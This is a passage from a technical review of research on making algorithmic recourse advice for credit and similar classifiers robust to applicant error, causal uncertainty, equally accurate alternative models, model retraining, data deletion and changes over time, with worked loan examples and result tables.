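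They compared PROBE with the Wachter search and two worst-case methods, ARAR and ROAR. ARAR is their name for the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. ROAR, by Upadhyay and colleagues, targets changes to the model rather than errors by the applicant. All features ranged from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and PROBE's target was a failure rate of at most 35%. Each cell of the table gives the average failure rate, then the average size of the recommended change, measured as the sum of absolute changes to the features. A dash means the method found valid advice for fewer than 10% of people.

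| Data and model | Wachter search | PROBE | ARAR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, linear | 46%, 0.62 | 34%, 1.56 | 2%, 2.68 | 0%, 3.56 |
| Reoffending, linear | 47%, 0.22 | 28%, 0.63 | 0%, 1.74 | 0%, 2.99 |
| Credit, linear | 45%, 0.49 | 24%, 0.60 | 35%, 1.27 | 0%, 1.74 |
| Census income, neural network | 50%, 0.30 | 35%, 1.43 | – | 0%, 19.8 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 46%, 0.20 | 33%, 0.80 | – | 1%, 6.41 |
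| Credit, neural network | 43%, 0.26 | 25%, 0.47 | – | – |

Advice from the Wachter search failed nearly half the time, as the theory predicts. For individual cases, advice from the standard methods failed up to 61% of the time. The failure rate can exceed one half when the boundary curves around the recommended point, so that applicants are refused on more than one side of it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues say that PROBE asks for changes about a third as large as the worst-case methods do, and that its advice is more robust. The results for linear models support only the first claim. PROBE asked for smaller changes in all six comparisons, but its advice failed more often in five of them. Its advantage is much clearer for neural networks, where the other two methods either found almost no valid advice or asked for very large changes. A failure rate of one in three is still high for someone about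 to spend a year saving, but an applicant could ask for a lower one, and Pawelczyk and colleagues tested targets down to 15%.

The table also overstates how much more applicants must change to get worst-case protection. ARAR used an uncertainty of 0.01, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. For a linear model, advice with just that margin would fail about 46% of the time. ARAR's failure rate on the census data was 2%, so its advice went roughly 20 times further past the boundary than the setting required. The search settings probably explain much of the extra change.

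By the formula, cutting the failure rate from 46% to 34% on the census data should require moving only about 0.03 farther from the boundary, yet PROBE's average cost rose by 0.94. Its search probably took an inefficient route.

### Setbacks that people can and cannot repair

An applicant who has saved £9,950 of a recommended £10,000 can save another £50, so counting her as a failure overstates the harm. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, therefore ask whether a person can still recover after something goes wrong, and how much more they would have to change. They separate the features that the advice changes from those it leaves alone.

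They prove that if the recommended change is the smallest that would secure approval, any shortfall in the features it alters leads to refusal, because a smaller change that was good enough would have been recommended instead. This result is stronger than the theorem of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which guarantees only that some nearby error is harmful. But the person can always make up the shortfall by continuing in the same direction.

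A change in a feature that the advice leaves alone can permanently rule out acceptance. For instance, a borrower may do everything the bank asked and still be refused because inflation, which she cannot lower, has risen and the bank has stopped offering that kind of loan.

For the features that the advice changes, Virgolin and Fracaros add the effort of repairing the largest plausible setback to the effort of following the advice. In their medical example, treating a vitamin deficiency takes 3 units of effort and treating blood pressure takes 4. The worst setbacks would add 2.5 and 1 respectively, so treating blood pressure becomes the better choice, with a total of 5 against 5.5. This calculation takes hardly any extra time. It makes a failed first attempt easier to repair but doesn't make the first attempt more likely to succeed.

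The remaining features are harder to protect. In an irregular model, a moderate change may lead to refusal even when the largest plausible change does not, so checking only the largest changes is not enough. Virgolin and Fracaros instead sample 64 possible changes and favour advice that still works under most of them.

They tested these ideas with random forests and neural networks on data about credit, income, house prices, worker productivity and reoffending. For each dataset they listed plausible problems, such as savings ending up 10% off target or a court delay adding two years to a defendant's age. They relied on their own judgement for these lists and expect that specialists would make better ones.

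A search that ignored robustness rarely found robust advice by luck, though results varied by dataset. With random forests, it gave the same recommendation as a search that allowed for setbacks in the changed features in 84% of cases on the house price data, but in only 4% on the income data. On the reoffending data, changes in the features that the advice left alone often made the planned outcome unreachable unless the search had allowed for them.

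When something went wrong, people who had followed ordinary advice typically needed five to ten times as much total effort as originally planned, and more than 100 times as much in the worst cases. Robust advice required one to seven times as much effort as ordinary advice before anything went wrong, but it usually made later repairs much easier. Sampling protected people less reliably, especially on the credit data.

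The largest multiples are hard to reconcile with the paper's cost formula, which adds a fixed amount for each changed feature and an amount that depends on the size of the change relative to the feature's range. Under this formula, repairing a setback in the same features should at most triple the total cost, unless the setback is larger than the whole range. The comparison is therefore better evidence that repairs can have a high cost than of how high that cost is.

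A person who acts in stages has more chances to notice and correct an error. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models noise in advice that people carry out as a sequence of actions.

### When the causal model is uncertain too

Causal neighbourhoods depend on knowing which features affect which, and data alone often cannot settle this. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. The data fit equally well with savings reducing debt or with debt preventing saving. The action that takes the least effort under each explanation fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either explanation.

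Li and colleagues propose two searches based on causal graphs, which are maps of which features affect which. The strict search looks for a single action that works under every graph compatible with the data. In the relaxed search, the action has to work under only a chosen share of those graphs. For each graph, they estimate effect sizes from data and require a larger margin where the estimates are less certain.

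The strict search can leave many people without advice. In a partly synthetic loan problem with four possible graphs, it found an action for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for only 20% when they could not. With eight possible graphs and no direct change to savings, the figure fell to 2%.

Relaxing the requirement gives more people advice, but the advice may be less likely to work. In one simulation with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the strict search found actions for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions worked under the true causal model. The relaxed search, which required success under 80% of the graphs, found actions for 436 people, but only 184 worked. An action could pass the relaxed search while failing under four graphs, possibly including the true one.

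All 436 of those actions had passed a fresh check against the estimated models, so a lender that tested its advice only this way would have reported a 100% success rate, when the real rate was 42%. Li and colleagues recommend telling people what share of the graphs an action works under and naming the graphs under which it fails.

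## Advice that depends on which of several accurate models was chosen

A lender could usually have trained other models as good as the one it chose. *Predictive multiplicity* means that several models have nearly equal accuracy but decide some individual cases differently. This makes advice partly arbitrary, even if nothing changes over time, because it depends on which of these models the lender happened to pick.

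Suppose that income and savings in the loan example have the same distribution and predict repayment equally well. Swapping the two weights then gives a second model that is exactly as accurate as the first:

score = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 1

Under the original model, A, the advice for the applicant at (0, 0) is to reach (0.8, 0.6). The second model, B, rejects that point, with a score of 0.48 + 0.48 − 1 = −0.04. The advice under B is to reach (0.6, 0.8), which A rejects by the same margin. The nearest point that both accept is about (0.714, 0.714), at a distance of 1.01, so she has to move only 1% farther to satisfy both models than to satisfy one. The choice of model matters much more if she cannot change her income, because she then has to raise her savings by 1.67 under A but only by 1.25 under B.

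### How much good models disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) considered all the models whose error rate was within a small margin of the best model's. They measured *ambiguity*, the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of these models, and *discrepancy*, the largest share of decisions that could change if one of them replaced the best model. Among linear models trained on a dataset about reoffending, they found one that was only 1% less accurate than the best but changed over 17% of the predictions. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

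Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus ε, because whenever two yes-or-no models disagree, one of them is wrong. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can therefore disagree about at most 10% of people. But this limit applies only to the real people in the data. A nearest counterfactual is an invented case on one model's decision boundary, where a small difference between models can reverse the decision. Even if two models agree about nearly every real applicant, people who follow the advice from one could often still be rejected by the other.

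### Data support as a remedy

In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) asked whether counterfactuals with data support are more likely than the nearest ones to remain valid under a different model. They call the nearest ones "sparse", although the counterfactual nearest by straight-line distance often changes every feature.

Requiring data support can never reduce the change an applicant must make under one fixed classifier, since it leaves fewer points to choose from. Pawelczyk and colleagues also argue that, given a perfect generative model of the data, the requirement at most doubles that change, but their proof does not establish that the classifier accepts the supported point. Suppose that all real applicants have savings close to 0 or close to 10, and that a classifier accepts anyone above 0.5. An applicant at 0 is then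 0.5 away from acceptance, but almost 10 away from the nearest accepted point with data support.

The possible benefit is a lower *cost of negative surprise*, which is the extra effort people need when a second model must also accept them. In the loan example, it is 0.01 if the applicant learns about both models before she acts. If she has already moved to (0.8, 0.6), she must move another 0.04 to satisfy B.

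Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average cost of satisfying two models. It does not depend directly on either model's overall error rate. It depends on how often each model refuses people who would have repaid, on the largest cost of recourse under each model, on the average scores of the people refused, and above all on a discrepancy term. This term is the average difference between the two models' scores, |f(x) − g(x)|, among people whom at least one of them refuses. (Marx and colleagues use the same word for a share of changed decisions.)

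The bound describes a population and doesn't show whether any one person is at risk. In the loan example, the two scores differ by 0.2 × |income − savings|, which is zero for the applicant at (0, 0). Her score is −1 under both models, yet if she follows the advice generated from one, she is still rejected under the other.

Pawelczyk and colleagues computed advice for one model and checked whether it would also work for others of similar accuracy. They used two public credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and HELOC has 23 features describing US homeowners who applied for a line of credit. To find counterfactuals supported by the data, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses cases and reconstructs them, and searched among its compressed cases. They compared this method with a greedy search for the nearest counterfactual and, for linear models, with the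 integer programs of Ustun and colleagues.

On Give Me Some Credit, roughly half or more of the advice transferred in every comparison, and about 70% or more did when both models were linear or both were random forests. Transfer was much harder on HELOC, where no method's advice succeeded in more than about 14% of cases when advice for a linear model was tested on a random forest. The data-supported advice generally transferred best, but on HELOC it did slightly worse than the nearest counterfactuals when advice for a random forest was tested on linear models. Its lead in the opposite direction has little practical value, because nearly all the advice failed.

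The data-supported advice also required larger changes on both datasets, though it often made more sense. One applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with three payments and over 90 days late with four. The integer program's advice was to have two payments that were 30 to 59 days late instead of three, and to add two that were 60 to 89 days late. The greedy search's advice was to have −0.13 property loans. The data-supported counterfactual had no late payments and a slightly higher income, which is a coherent profile of a good borrower. It is less useful as advice because the applicant cannot undo past late payments.

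### Networks that differ only in their random start

Linear models and random forests are quite different, so some disagreement between them is unsurprising. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks that were nearly identical. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds, and another 100, each with a single record left out of the training data.

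The table gives the share of cases in which a network with a different seed rejected the advice, then the advice's average straight-line distance. The ordinary search widens the permitted distance until it finds an accepted point. The data-support column covers the autoencoder method of Pawelczyk and colleagues.

| Data | Ordinary search | Stable Neighbor Search | Data support |
|---|---|---|---|
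| German credit | 61%, 1.02 | 12%, 3.03 | 35%, 7.15 |
| HELOC | 11%, 0.32 | 0%, 1.79 | 15%, 1.35 |
| Taiwanese credit | 24%, 0.75 | 11%, 2.78 | 20%, 4.24 |
| Seizures | 94%, 1.36 | 16%, 3.60 | 11%, 13.66 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 9%, 0.08 | 0%, 0.22 | 6%, 1.07 |
| Warfarin dosing | 12%, 0.31 | 2%, 0.50 | 1%, 2.62 |

Leaving out one record usually made less of the advice fail than changing the seed did, but 28% of the ordinary advice still failed on German credit and 94% on the seizure data. Data support looks like a weaker remedy here than in the earlier experiments. Its advice required moving four to thirteen times as far as the ordinary search's, and failed slightly more often on HELOC. It still failed much less often there than advice from two other searches for nearby counterfactuals, which failed 43% and 61% of the time, so its advantage depends heavily on the method it is compared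 with.

Recommending a larger change does not reliably solve the problem either. Moving further past the decision boundary always makes advice safer in a linear model, but a neural network can have several boundaries, and Black and colleagues prove that moving away from one can bring a person closer to another. In their data, the size of the recommended change explained at most 17% of the variation in how often advice failed, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets.

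Those percentages don't establish that the geometry of neural networks is the cause, because a high cost may only mean that a person started far from the boundary. In the loan example, an applicant at (−1, −1) has to move 2.4 just to reach A's boundary. B then gives her a score of about −0.10, which is worse than the −0.04 it gives the applicant who moved only 1.

Black and colleagues propose a remedy called Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. In practice, it maximises the average output at ten points on a straight line from the all-zeros case to the candidate. The supporting theorem covers only changes to the network's last layer and gives no upper limit on how often advice fails, so the method has to be judged by the results in the table. It reduced failures on every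 dataset, but its counterfactuals were 1.6 to 5.6 times as far from the original case as those from the ordinary search.

### Searching across the whole set of good models

A lender could instead describe the set of good models and look for advice that works under all of them. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) does this for models whose training loss is within ε of the minimum. Listing all these models is impossible, so the method approximates the set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights. The ellipsoid is long in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. For example, if income and savings tend to rise together, shifting weight from one to the other may change the loss very little.

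This shape gives a formula for the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid would assign to a point x:

lowest score = θ·x − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here θ is the best model's weights, and H is a matrix measuring how steeply the loss rises as the weights change. ElliCE searches for the nearest x whose lowest score still reaches the threshold. Turbal and colleagues prove that the distance to this x strictly increases with ε.

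The loan example shows how quickly the required change can grow. Suppose the set is a circle containing every pair of weights within 0.283 of (0.8, 0.6), just wide enough to include B. The formula then subtracts 0.283 times the length of x, and the nearest safe point is 1/(1 − 0.283), or about 1.39, away. The nearest point that satisfies A and B alone is only 1.01 away. The rest of the increase comes from models such as (0.57, 0.43), which put less weight on both features and so require more of both. A real ellipsoid might exclude such models if they fit the data poorly, so its shape matters as much as its size.

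In tests with neural networks, Turbal and colleagues counted advice as robust only if every model in a test set accepted it. On HELOC, all of ElliCE's advice passed, with an average distance of 3.53 when the test networks had different random seeds and 5.06 when the researchers had deliberately changed the weights as far as the loss limit allowed. Advice from T:Rex, an earlier method, had a distance of about 3, but only 83% of it passed with the random-seed networks and none passed with the deliberately altered ones. For neural networks, ElliCE's guarantee applies only to changes in the last layer, so its success with fully retrained networks is an experimental finding.

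Advice computed with an ellipsoid can also be impossible to follow. ElliCE advised a 44-year-old man who had asked to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months to borrow 7,584 marks over 37 months and to be 54 years old. When age and other personal features were held fixed, it recommended borrowing 7,073 marks over about 35 months and registering a telephone.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, use a sample of models instead of a formula. They train 40 models on random resamples of the data and average the acceptance probabilities that the models give each real case. A generative model then learns what real cases look like at each level of consensus, and the search finds a nearby, realistic point above a chosen level. They describe this level as the share of models that must agree, but an average of 0.7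 could mean that all 40 models give a probability of 0.7, or that 28 give a probability of 1 and 12 give a probability of 0.

The advice was tested on 30 new models trained on other samples from the same population. Here, the models are neural networks trained on the HELOC dataset, and distance is the sum of absolute changes.

| Method | New models that accepted, on average | Distance |
|---|---|---|
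| Similar search without consensus | 65.4% | 1.79 |
| Consensus of 0.7 | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| Consensus of 0.8 | 96.6% | 2.56 |
| Consensus of 0.9 | 97.7% | 3.25 |

The first step greatly increased protection and added 22% to the distance. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 added another 48% to the distance but less than five percentage points of protection. These figures are averages over models, a more lenient standard than acceptance by every model. The method has no formal guarantee, and Kostrzewa and colleagues warn that it may fail if the real change lies outside the range of the 40 models.

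### Whether advice should satisfy every good model

If the lender keeps model A, the applicant gains nothing from extra effort to satisfy model B. This objection to advice that satisfies several models applies differently in two situations that Jiang, Leofante and colleagues distinguish in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. In one, a single model has made the decision and the others are possible replacements. In the other, the decision is still open and several models will make it together, so each model's output matters from the start.

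Requiring every model to accept the advice can also leave people with no recourse. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) points out that there may be no point that all the models accept, or that the nearest one may require a larger change than a person can make. An applicant who can only raise her savings, and by no more than 1.5, has recourse under B but not under A. Jabbari therefore fixes a limit on the change and looks for the advice whose lowest score across the models is as high as possible. In the experiments, requiring acceptance by more diverse models could substantially reduce the share of advice that worked.

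Choosing the point with the best worst-case score can even harm the applicant. If she starts at (0, 0) with a budget of exactly 1, that point is about (0.707, 0.707), which both models reject with a score of −0.01. With the same effort she could have reached (0.8, 0.6), which A accepts, and had a chance of approval.

The lender is in a much better position than the applicant to remove this uncertainty, since it knows which model it uses and can promise to honour the advice. If it does, the valid advice that demands the least effort, with a margin for ordinary errors, is enough. Broader advice is worth the extra effort when nobody can make such a promise, such as when the lender is about to retrain its model or the applicant plans to try several lenders. A moderate level of consensus then seems more sensible than unanimity, given how little the last few percentage points added on HELOC.

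Perhaps some applicants should not receive advice. Model A accepts a person with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.6, while B refuses her, although the two models are equally accurate. If the lender uses B and tells her to save a little more, she has to do so only because it chose B over A. Marx and colleagues argue that people in her position should be able to contest the decision and have a say in which model the lender uses.

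## Advice that fails after the model is updated

A lender may use one model when it gives advice and another when the applicant reapplies. Lenders retrain their models because new repayment records arrive, the economy changes or someone finds errors in the old data. An applicant who spends eighteen months building up her savings may therefore be acting on advice from a model that the lender no longer uses.

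Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this makes advice fail. They trained a model on one dataset and computed recourse for the people it refused. They then trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on changed data, and measured how much of the old advice failed under the second model. The table gives the percentage of advice from the Wachter search that failed. A dash means the search found no advice to test.

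| Model | Bail records, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | – |
| Larger neural network | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy did not predict these failures. On the bail data, the second logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the first, at 95.4% against 94%, yet nearly all the advice failed under it. Advice from other search methods also failed, though with a different model or dataset. Causal recourse, for example, failed in 96% of cases for random forests on the corrected credit data.

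The student results are the least relevant to ordinary updates, because few organisations would replace a model for one country with a model trained only on data from another. The samples are also small, with 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait. Some of the neural-network failures may be unrelated to the data, since Black and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can make advice fail.

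The extreme percentages arise because most advice ends just past the decision boundary, so a small shift in the wrong direction can defeat nearly all of it at once. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ further from the applicants without changing its angle:

share of advice that fails = 1 − exp(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. The formula assumes that the search has the same chance of stopping at every step once it has crossed the boundary. If the boundary moves away from the applicants by a tenth of the average overshoot, about 10% of the advice fails. If it moves by the whole average overshoot, 63% fails, and at three times that distance 95% fails. If the boundary moves towards the applicants, none of the advice fails.

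Their simulations are consistent with this. In one, the true rule for who should be accepted stayed the same and only the average applicant changed. Shifts in one direction left the advice valid, but in the other direction, more of the advice failed as the shift grew, even though every model was over 99% accurate.

### Preparing for the worst plausible update

Upadhyay and colleagues designed ROAR to find advice that would survive such updates. It looks for the altered data x″ that minimises

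max over δ in Δ of [ loss(M_δ(x″), 1) ] + λ × c(x, x″)

M_δ is the model after a change δ to its weights, and Δ is the set of changes to guard against. The loss is small when the changed model confidently accepts x″, and c is the cost of recourse. Because λ multiplies the cost here, rather than the prediction term as in the Wachter objective, a larger λ produces smaller changes to the input and weaker protection. The set Δ can allow each weight to move within a fixed range, or it can limit the length of δ as a vector.

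The algorithm starts from the applicant's own data and alternates between two steps:

1. It finds the change in Δ that makes the model least favourable to the current advice.
2. It moves the advice slightly in the direction that lowers the objective under that changed model.

ROAR repeats these steps until the objective stops improving. The method is adapted from adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs altered to be as difficult as possible. ROAR instead alters the model's weights, and it adjusts the advice rather than training the model.

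In the loan example, suppose the two weights can change by a combined length of up to 0.1. The worst such change lowers the score of a point x by 0.1 times its distance from (0, 0). The applicant's target therefore moves from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.89, 0.67), and her cost rises from 1 to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If each weight can instead fall by up to 0.1 separately, the worst model has weights of 0.7 and 0.5, and the cost is about 1.16. If the lender might also raise its threshold by 0.1, the cost rises to about 1.28.

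For neural networks and other non-linear models, ROAR first uses a method called LIME to fit a linear approximation to the original model's outputs near the applicant. It then chooses advice meant to withstand changes to this approximation. The advice can fail even without an update if the approximation is inaccurate at the point where the applicant ends up.

#### Two theorems about the method

The first theorem gives a minimum for how often ordinary advice fails after an update to a linear model. It assumes that the recommended points follow the same normal distribution as real applicants. The underlying idea is simple. If the new model refuses 5 percentage points more of this population than the old one, at least 5% of the population must have gone from acceptance to refusal. The final version of the paper by Upadhyay and colleagues expresses the minimum as

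½ × √(2e/π) × √(β − 1)/β × exp(−βm²/(4s²)) − ½ × erfc(−m′/(√2 × ‖w′‖))

Here m and m′ are the average scores under the old and new models, s is the standard deviation of the old scores, and w′ denotes the new model's weights. erfc measures the tail of a normal distribution, and β is any number above 1 that makes the result useful.

This formula has an error. Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the weights have length 1, and the average score is 2.83 below the threshold. With β = 1.2, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 2% even if the new model is identical to the old one. Doubling the exponent removes the contradiction.

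The comparison of refusal rates is valid, but it can miss many cases where advice fails. If income and savings have the same distribution, models A and B from the loan example refuse the same number of people, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, even though B rejects the nearest counterfactual for A.

The second theorem limits how much more ROAR's advice can cost than ordinary advice with data support. With probability 1 − η, the extra cost is at most

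(1/λ) × [ L/‖w′‖ + D × √(½ log(1/η)) ]

L is the average loss of the ordinary advice under the worst-case model, and D is the largest distance between any two possible people. The limit is very loose. If cost is straight-line distance, the extra cost cannot exceed D, but at 95% confidence the second term alone is 1.22 × D/λ. The theorem can therefore be informative only when λ is above 1.22. On the business loans described below, the limit on average cost was 51, while the measured average was about 3.

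#### Tests on real changes in data

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three changes. The first corrected coding errors in German credit records. The second replaced a model trained on loans to Californian small businesses up to 2006 with one trained on loans up to 2012. The third replaced a model trained on students at one Portuguese school with one trained on students at two schools.

Each cell gives the percentage of advice that the new model accepted, followed by the average sum of absolute changes to the features.

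| Change in data | Wachter search, logistic regression | ROAR, logistic regression | Wachter search, neural network | ROAR, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 54%, 1.02 | 94%, 3.13 | 47%, 0.55 | 72%, 1.83 |
| Later business loans | 31%, 3.57 | 98%, 3.14 | 52%, 3.78 | 97%, 4.90 |
| Second school | 29%, 8.37 | 67%, 10.88 | 48%, 10.09 | 97%, 21.05 |

ROAR's advice survived more often in all six comparisons, but its cost varied. On the credit data, it cost about three times as much as the Wachter search's advice. On the business loans with logistic regression, it cost slightly less, mainly because the Wachter search was inefficient there. The integer programs of Ustun and colleagues found advice that was valid for the old model at an average cost of 1.50, but only 16% of it survived the update.

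The weakest neural-network result was on the credit data, where the old model already rejected 22% of ROAR's advice. The linear approximation of the network probably caused those rejections, since the model had not yet changed. The figures are also noisy. The 54% for the Wachter search, for instance, has a margin of plus or minus 27 percentage points across five rounds of testing.

### Testing the same advice against eight kinds of update

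Researchers have usually tested each robust method against the kind of update it was built for, so the methods' published scores are hard to compare. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran the same tests on six robust methods and two simple ones, using four datasets and five neural networks trained on each. For every network, they made 200 changed versions, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, and checked whether advice computed for the original still led to the desired decision under these versions.

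The kinds of change differed considerably in how many decisions they altered:

| Change to the network | Test cases decided differently |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.9% |
| Different number or size of layers | 4.7% |
| New random initial weights | 4.6% |
| Flipping 1–10% of the training labels | 3.7% |
| Different training settings | 3.1% |
| Adding new records | 2.2% |
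| Deleting 1–10% of the records | 1.9% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

Besides ROAR, the robust methods were:

- **RBR**, which models the data around the decision boundary and guards against the worst nearby distribution.
- **RobX**, which requires the current network to give high and steady scores to random points around the advice. If the advice fails this test, RobX moves it towards an accepted training case that passes.
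- **BetaRCE**, which tests the advice on a sample of retrained models.
- **RNCE** and **APΔS**, which test the advice against small changes to the network's weights.

The next table gives the percentage of initially valid advice that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, followed by the distance. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the median absolute deviation.

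| Method | Breast cancer data | HELOC credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 67.8%, 1.16 | 52.1%, 0.44 |
| Nearest accepted training case | 94.8%, 1.55 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| ROAR | 94.9%, 1.23 | 92.7%, 0.48 |
| RBR | 77.1%, 1.10 | 66.8%, 0.49 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| RobX, standard setting | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 0.96 |

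The averages hide some large differences between kinds of change. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's advice remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from new initial weights. Anyone who had tested APΔS only on small weight changes would have greatly overestimated how much of its advice would remain valid after retraining.

RobX was the most dependable method, with at least 99.4% of its advice remaining valid for every dataset and every kind of model change. On HELOC, however, the changes it recommended were about 2.2 times as large as those from the Wachter search. A stricter setting made them another 43% larger, although there were almost no failures left to prevent.

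Distance alone does not explain why the robust methods' advice survives model updates more often. On HELOC, APΔS's advice was closer to the applicant than the Wachter search's, yet it survived far more often. Advice based on the nearest accepted training case required about as much change as the robust methods' advice, but was 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to survive on three of the four datasets.

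ROAR did well on this measure, with 93% to 95% of its valid advice surviving on every dataset. Its problem was again that the original network rejected some of its advice. On the wine quality data, the network accepted only 73% of it, so only 68% of the people who asked for advice got advice that worked both before and after the change. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore want researchers to report separately how often a method returns advice, how often the current model accepts it, and how often it survives an update.

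All the training data came from the same population, so none of the eight changes represents a different economy or a new group of applicants. RobX's near-perfect record is therefore good evidence about routine retraining but much weaker evidence about the kind of shift that Rawal and colleagues studied. The benchmark also treated every feature as something people can change.

### What a formal certificate covers

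Some methods come with a certificate, a proof that the advice will survive a defined set of model changes. RNCE's certificate covers every change that moves no weight by more than a set amount, which is 0.005 in the benchmark. The method works out the range of scores the changed networks could give, and approves the advice only if the lowest score means acceptance.

APΔS certifies advice probabilistically by sampling. It draws 1,378 random changes to the network's weights and requires the advice to stay valid under all of them. If fewer than 99.5% of possible changes left the advice valid, the chance of passing every trial would be less than 0.995 to the power of 1,378, or about 0.1%. Passing therefore gives 99.9% confidence that the advice stays valid under at least 99.5% of such changes.

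The certificate covers only model changes of a limited size, which Kostrzewa and Zięba set by giving each network ten small updates, each a single pass through some new data. On the breast cancer data, no weight moved by more than about 0.008. Retraining from new initial weights is a different kind of change, so the drop to 11% does not contradict the certificate.

Widening the certificate to include full retraining did not work. On the breast cancer data, independently trained networks differed by 0.62 to 0.71 in at least one weight. When Kostrzewa and Zięba gave APΔS a range that large, it found no advice for anyone they tried. Networks with very different weights can still make similar decisions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, for example, changes many weights but no predictions. A certificate that covers all weights within a wide range therefore also covers a huge number of networks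 that no lender would use.

Advice can also survive model changes that its certificate doesn't cover. In the loan example, advice that guards against weight changes of length up to 0.1 leads to (0.89, 0.67). Model B is 0.283 away from A but still accepts this point, with a score of about 0.07. RNCE's advice likewise survived about 98% to 99% of the changes in the benchmark, most of which its certificate did not cover. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and warn that other ways of retraining could produce many failures.

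Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, define the permitted change differently. They use models that have a probability distribution over their weights, and look for advice that gets a high average probability of acceptance with little variation. If that average is at least 1 − δ before the update, then afterwards it is at least

1 − δ − 2 × √(KL/2)

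where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution over the weights has moved. In one test, adding 1% more data produced a divergence of 0.00033. Starting from a probability of 0.998, the bound guaranteed at least 0.972, and the actual probability stayed at 0.998.

That update was very small. If the initial guarantee is 0.95, the bound falls below one half once the divergence exceeds about 0.1. In a model that treats its weights as independent, the divergence adds up across them, so tiny shifts in many weights could push a large network past this limit. The lender cannot calculate the divergence until it has trained the new model, and by then it can test the old advice on that model directly.

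### Updates after people withdraw their data

Data protection law can force an organisation to update its model. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to delete their data, and some legal scholars argue that it may be illegal to keep using a model trained on the deleted records. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines how much a few deletions could damage the advice that other people had received.

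For linear regression, they use a standard formula for how much the weights change when record i disappears:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ × rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

X is the table of training data, and xᵢ is the person's row in it. The residual rᵢ is the model's error for that person, and the leverage hᵢ measures how unusual the person's features are. The most influential records therefore tend to be those of people with unusual features whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

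The experiments used law school and HELOC data. A greedy search tried deleting each record, kept the deletion that made the most advice fail, and repeated the process. For linear models, deleting as few as five records caused up to 95% of the advice to fail. (The paper's abstract gives the number of deletions as two.) For models that approximate very wide neural networks, it took about nine deletions.

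These are worst cases, and random deletions did much less damage. Real deletion requests are unlikely to come from exactly the most harmful combination of people unless a group coordinates them. Pawelczyk and colleagues' definition of success probably also made the results worse. They searched for advice that would reach a target score, then counted it as failed if the new score fell below that same target. This left no margin, so deletions that lowered everyone's score very slightly could invalidate almost all the advice.

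They suggest leaving the most influential records out of training from the start. In their first tests, this reduced failures by up to 6 percentage points, but the model would learn nothing from some of the most unusual people in the data. They also suggest differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, but they did not test it.

### When time changes the applicant

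Even if the lender never updates its model, the applicant's circumstances can change while she follows the advice. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. They keep the model fixed and let people's features follow trends, such as rising prices or a weakening job market.

A safety margin delays failure without preventing it. Suppose the applicant in the loan example follows advice with a margin of 0.1, but incomes like hers fall by 0.05 a year. After two years her score has fallen by 0.08, and she still qualifies. After three years it has fallen by 0.12, and she no longer does. De Toni and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed margin, some trend and some delay will make the advice fail.

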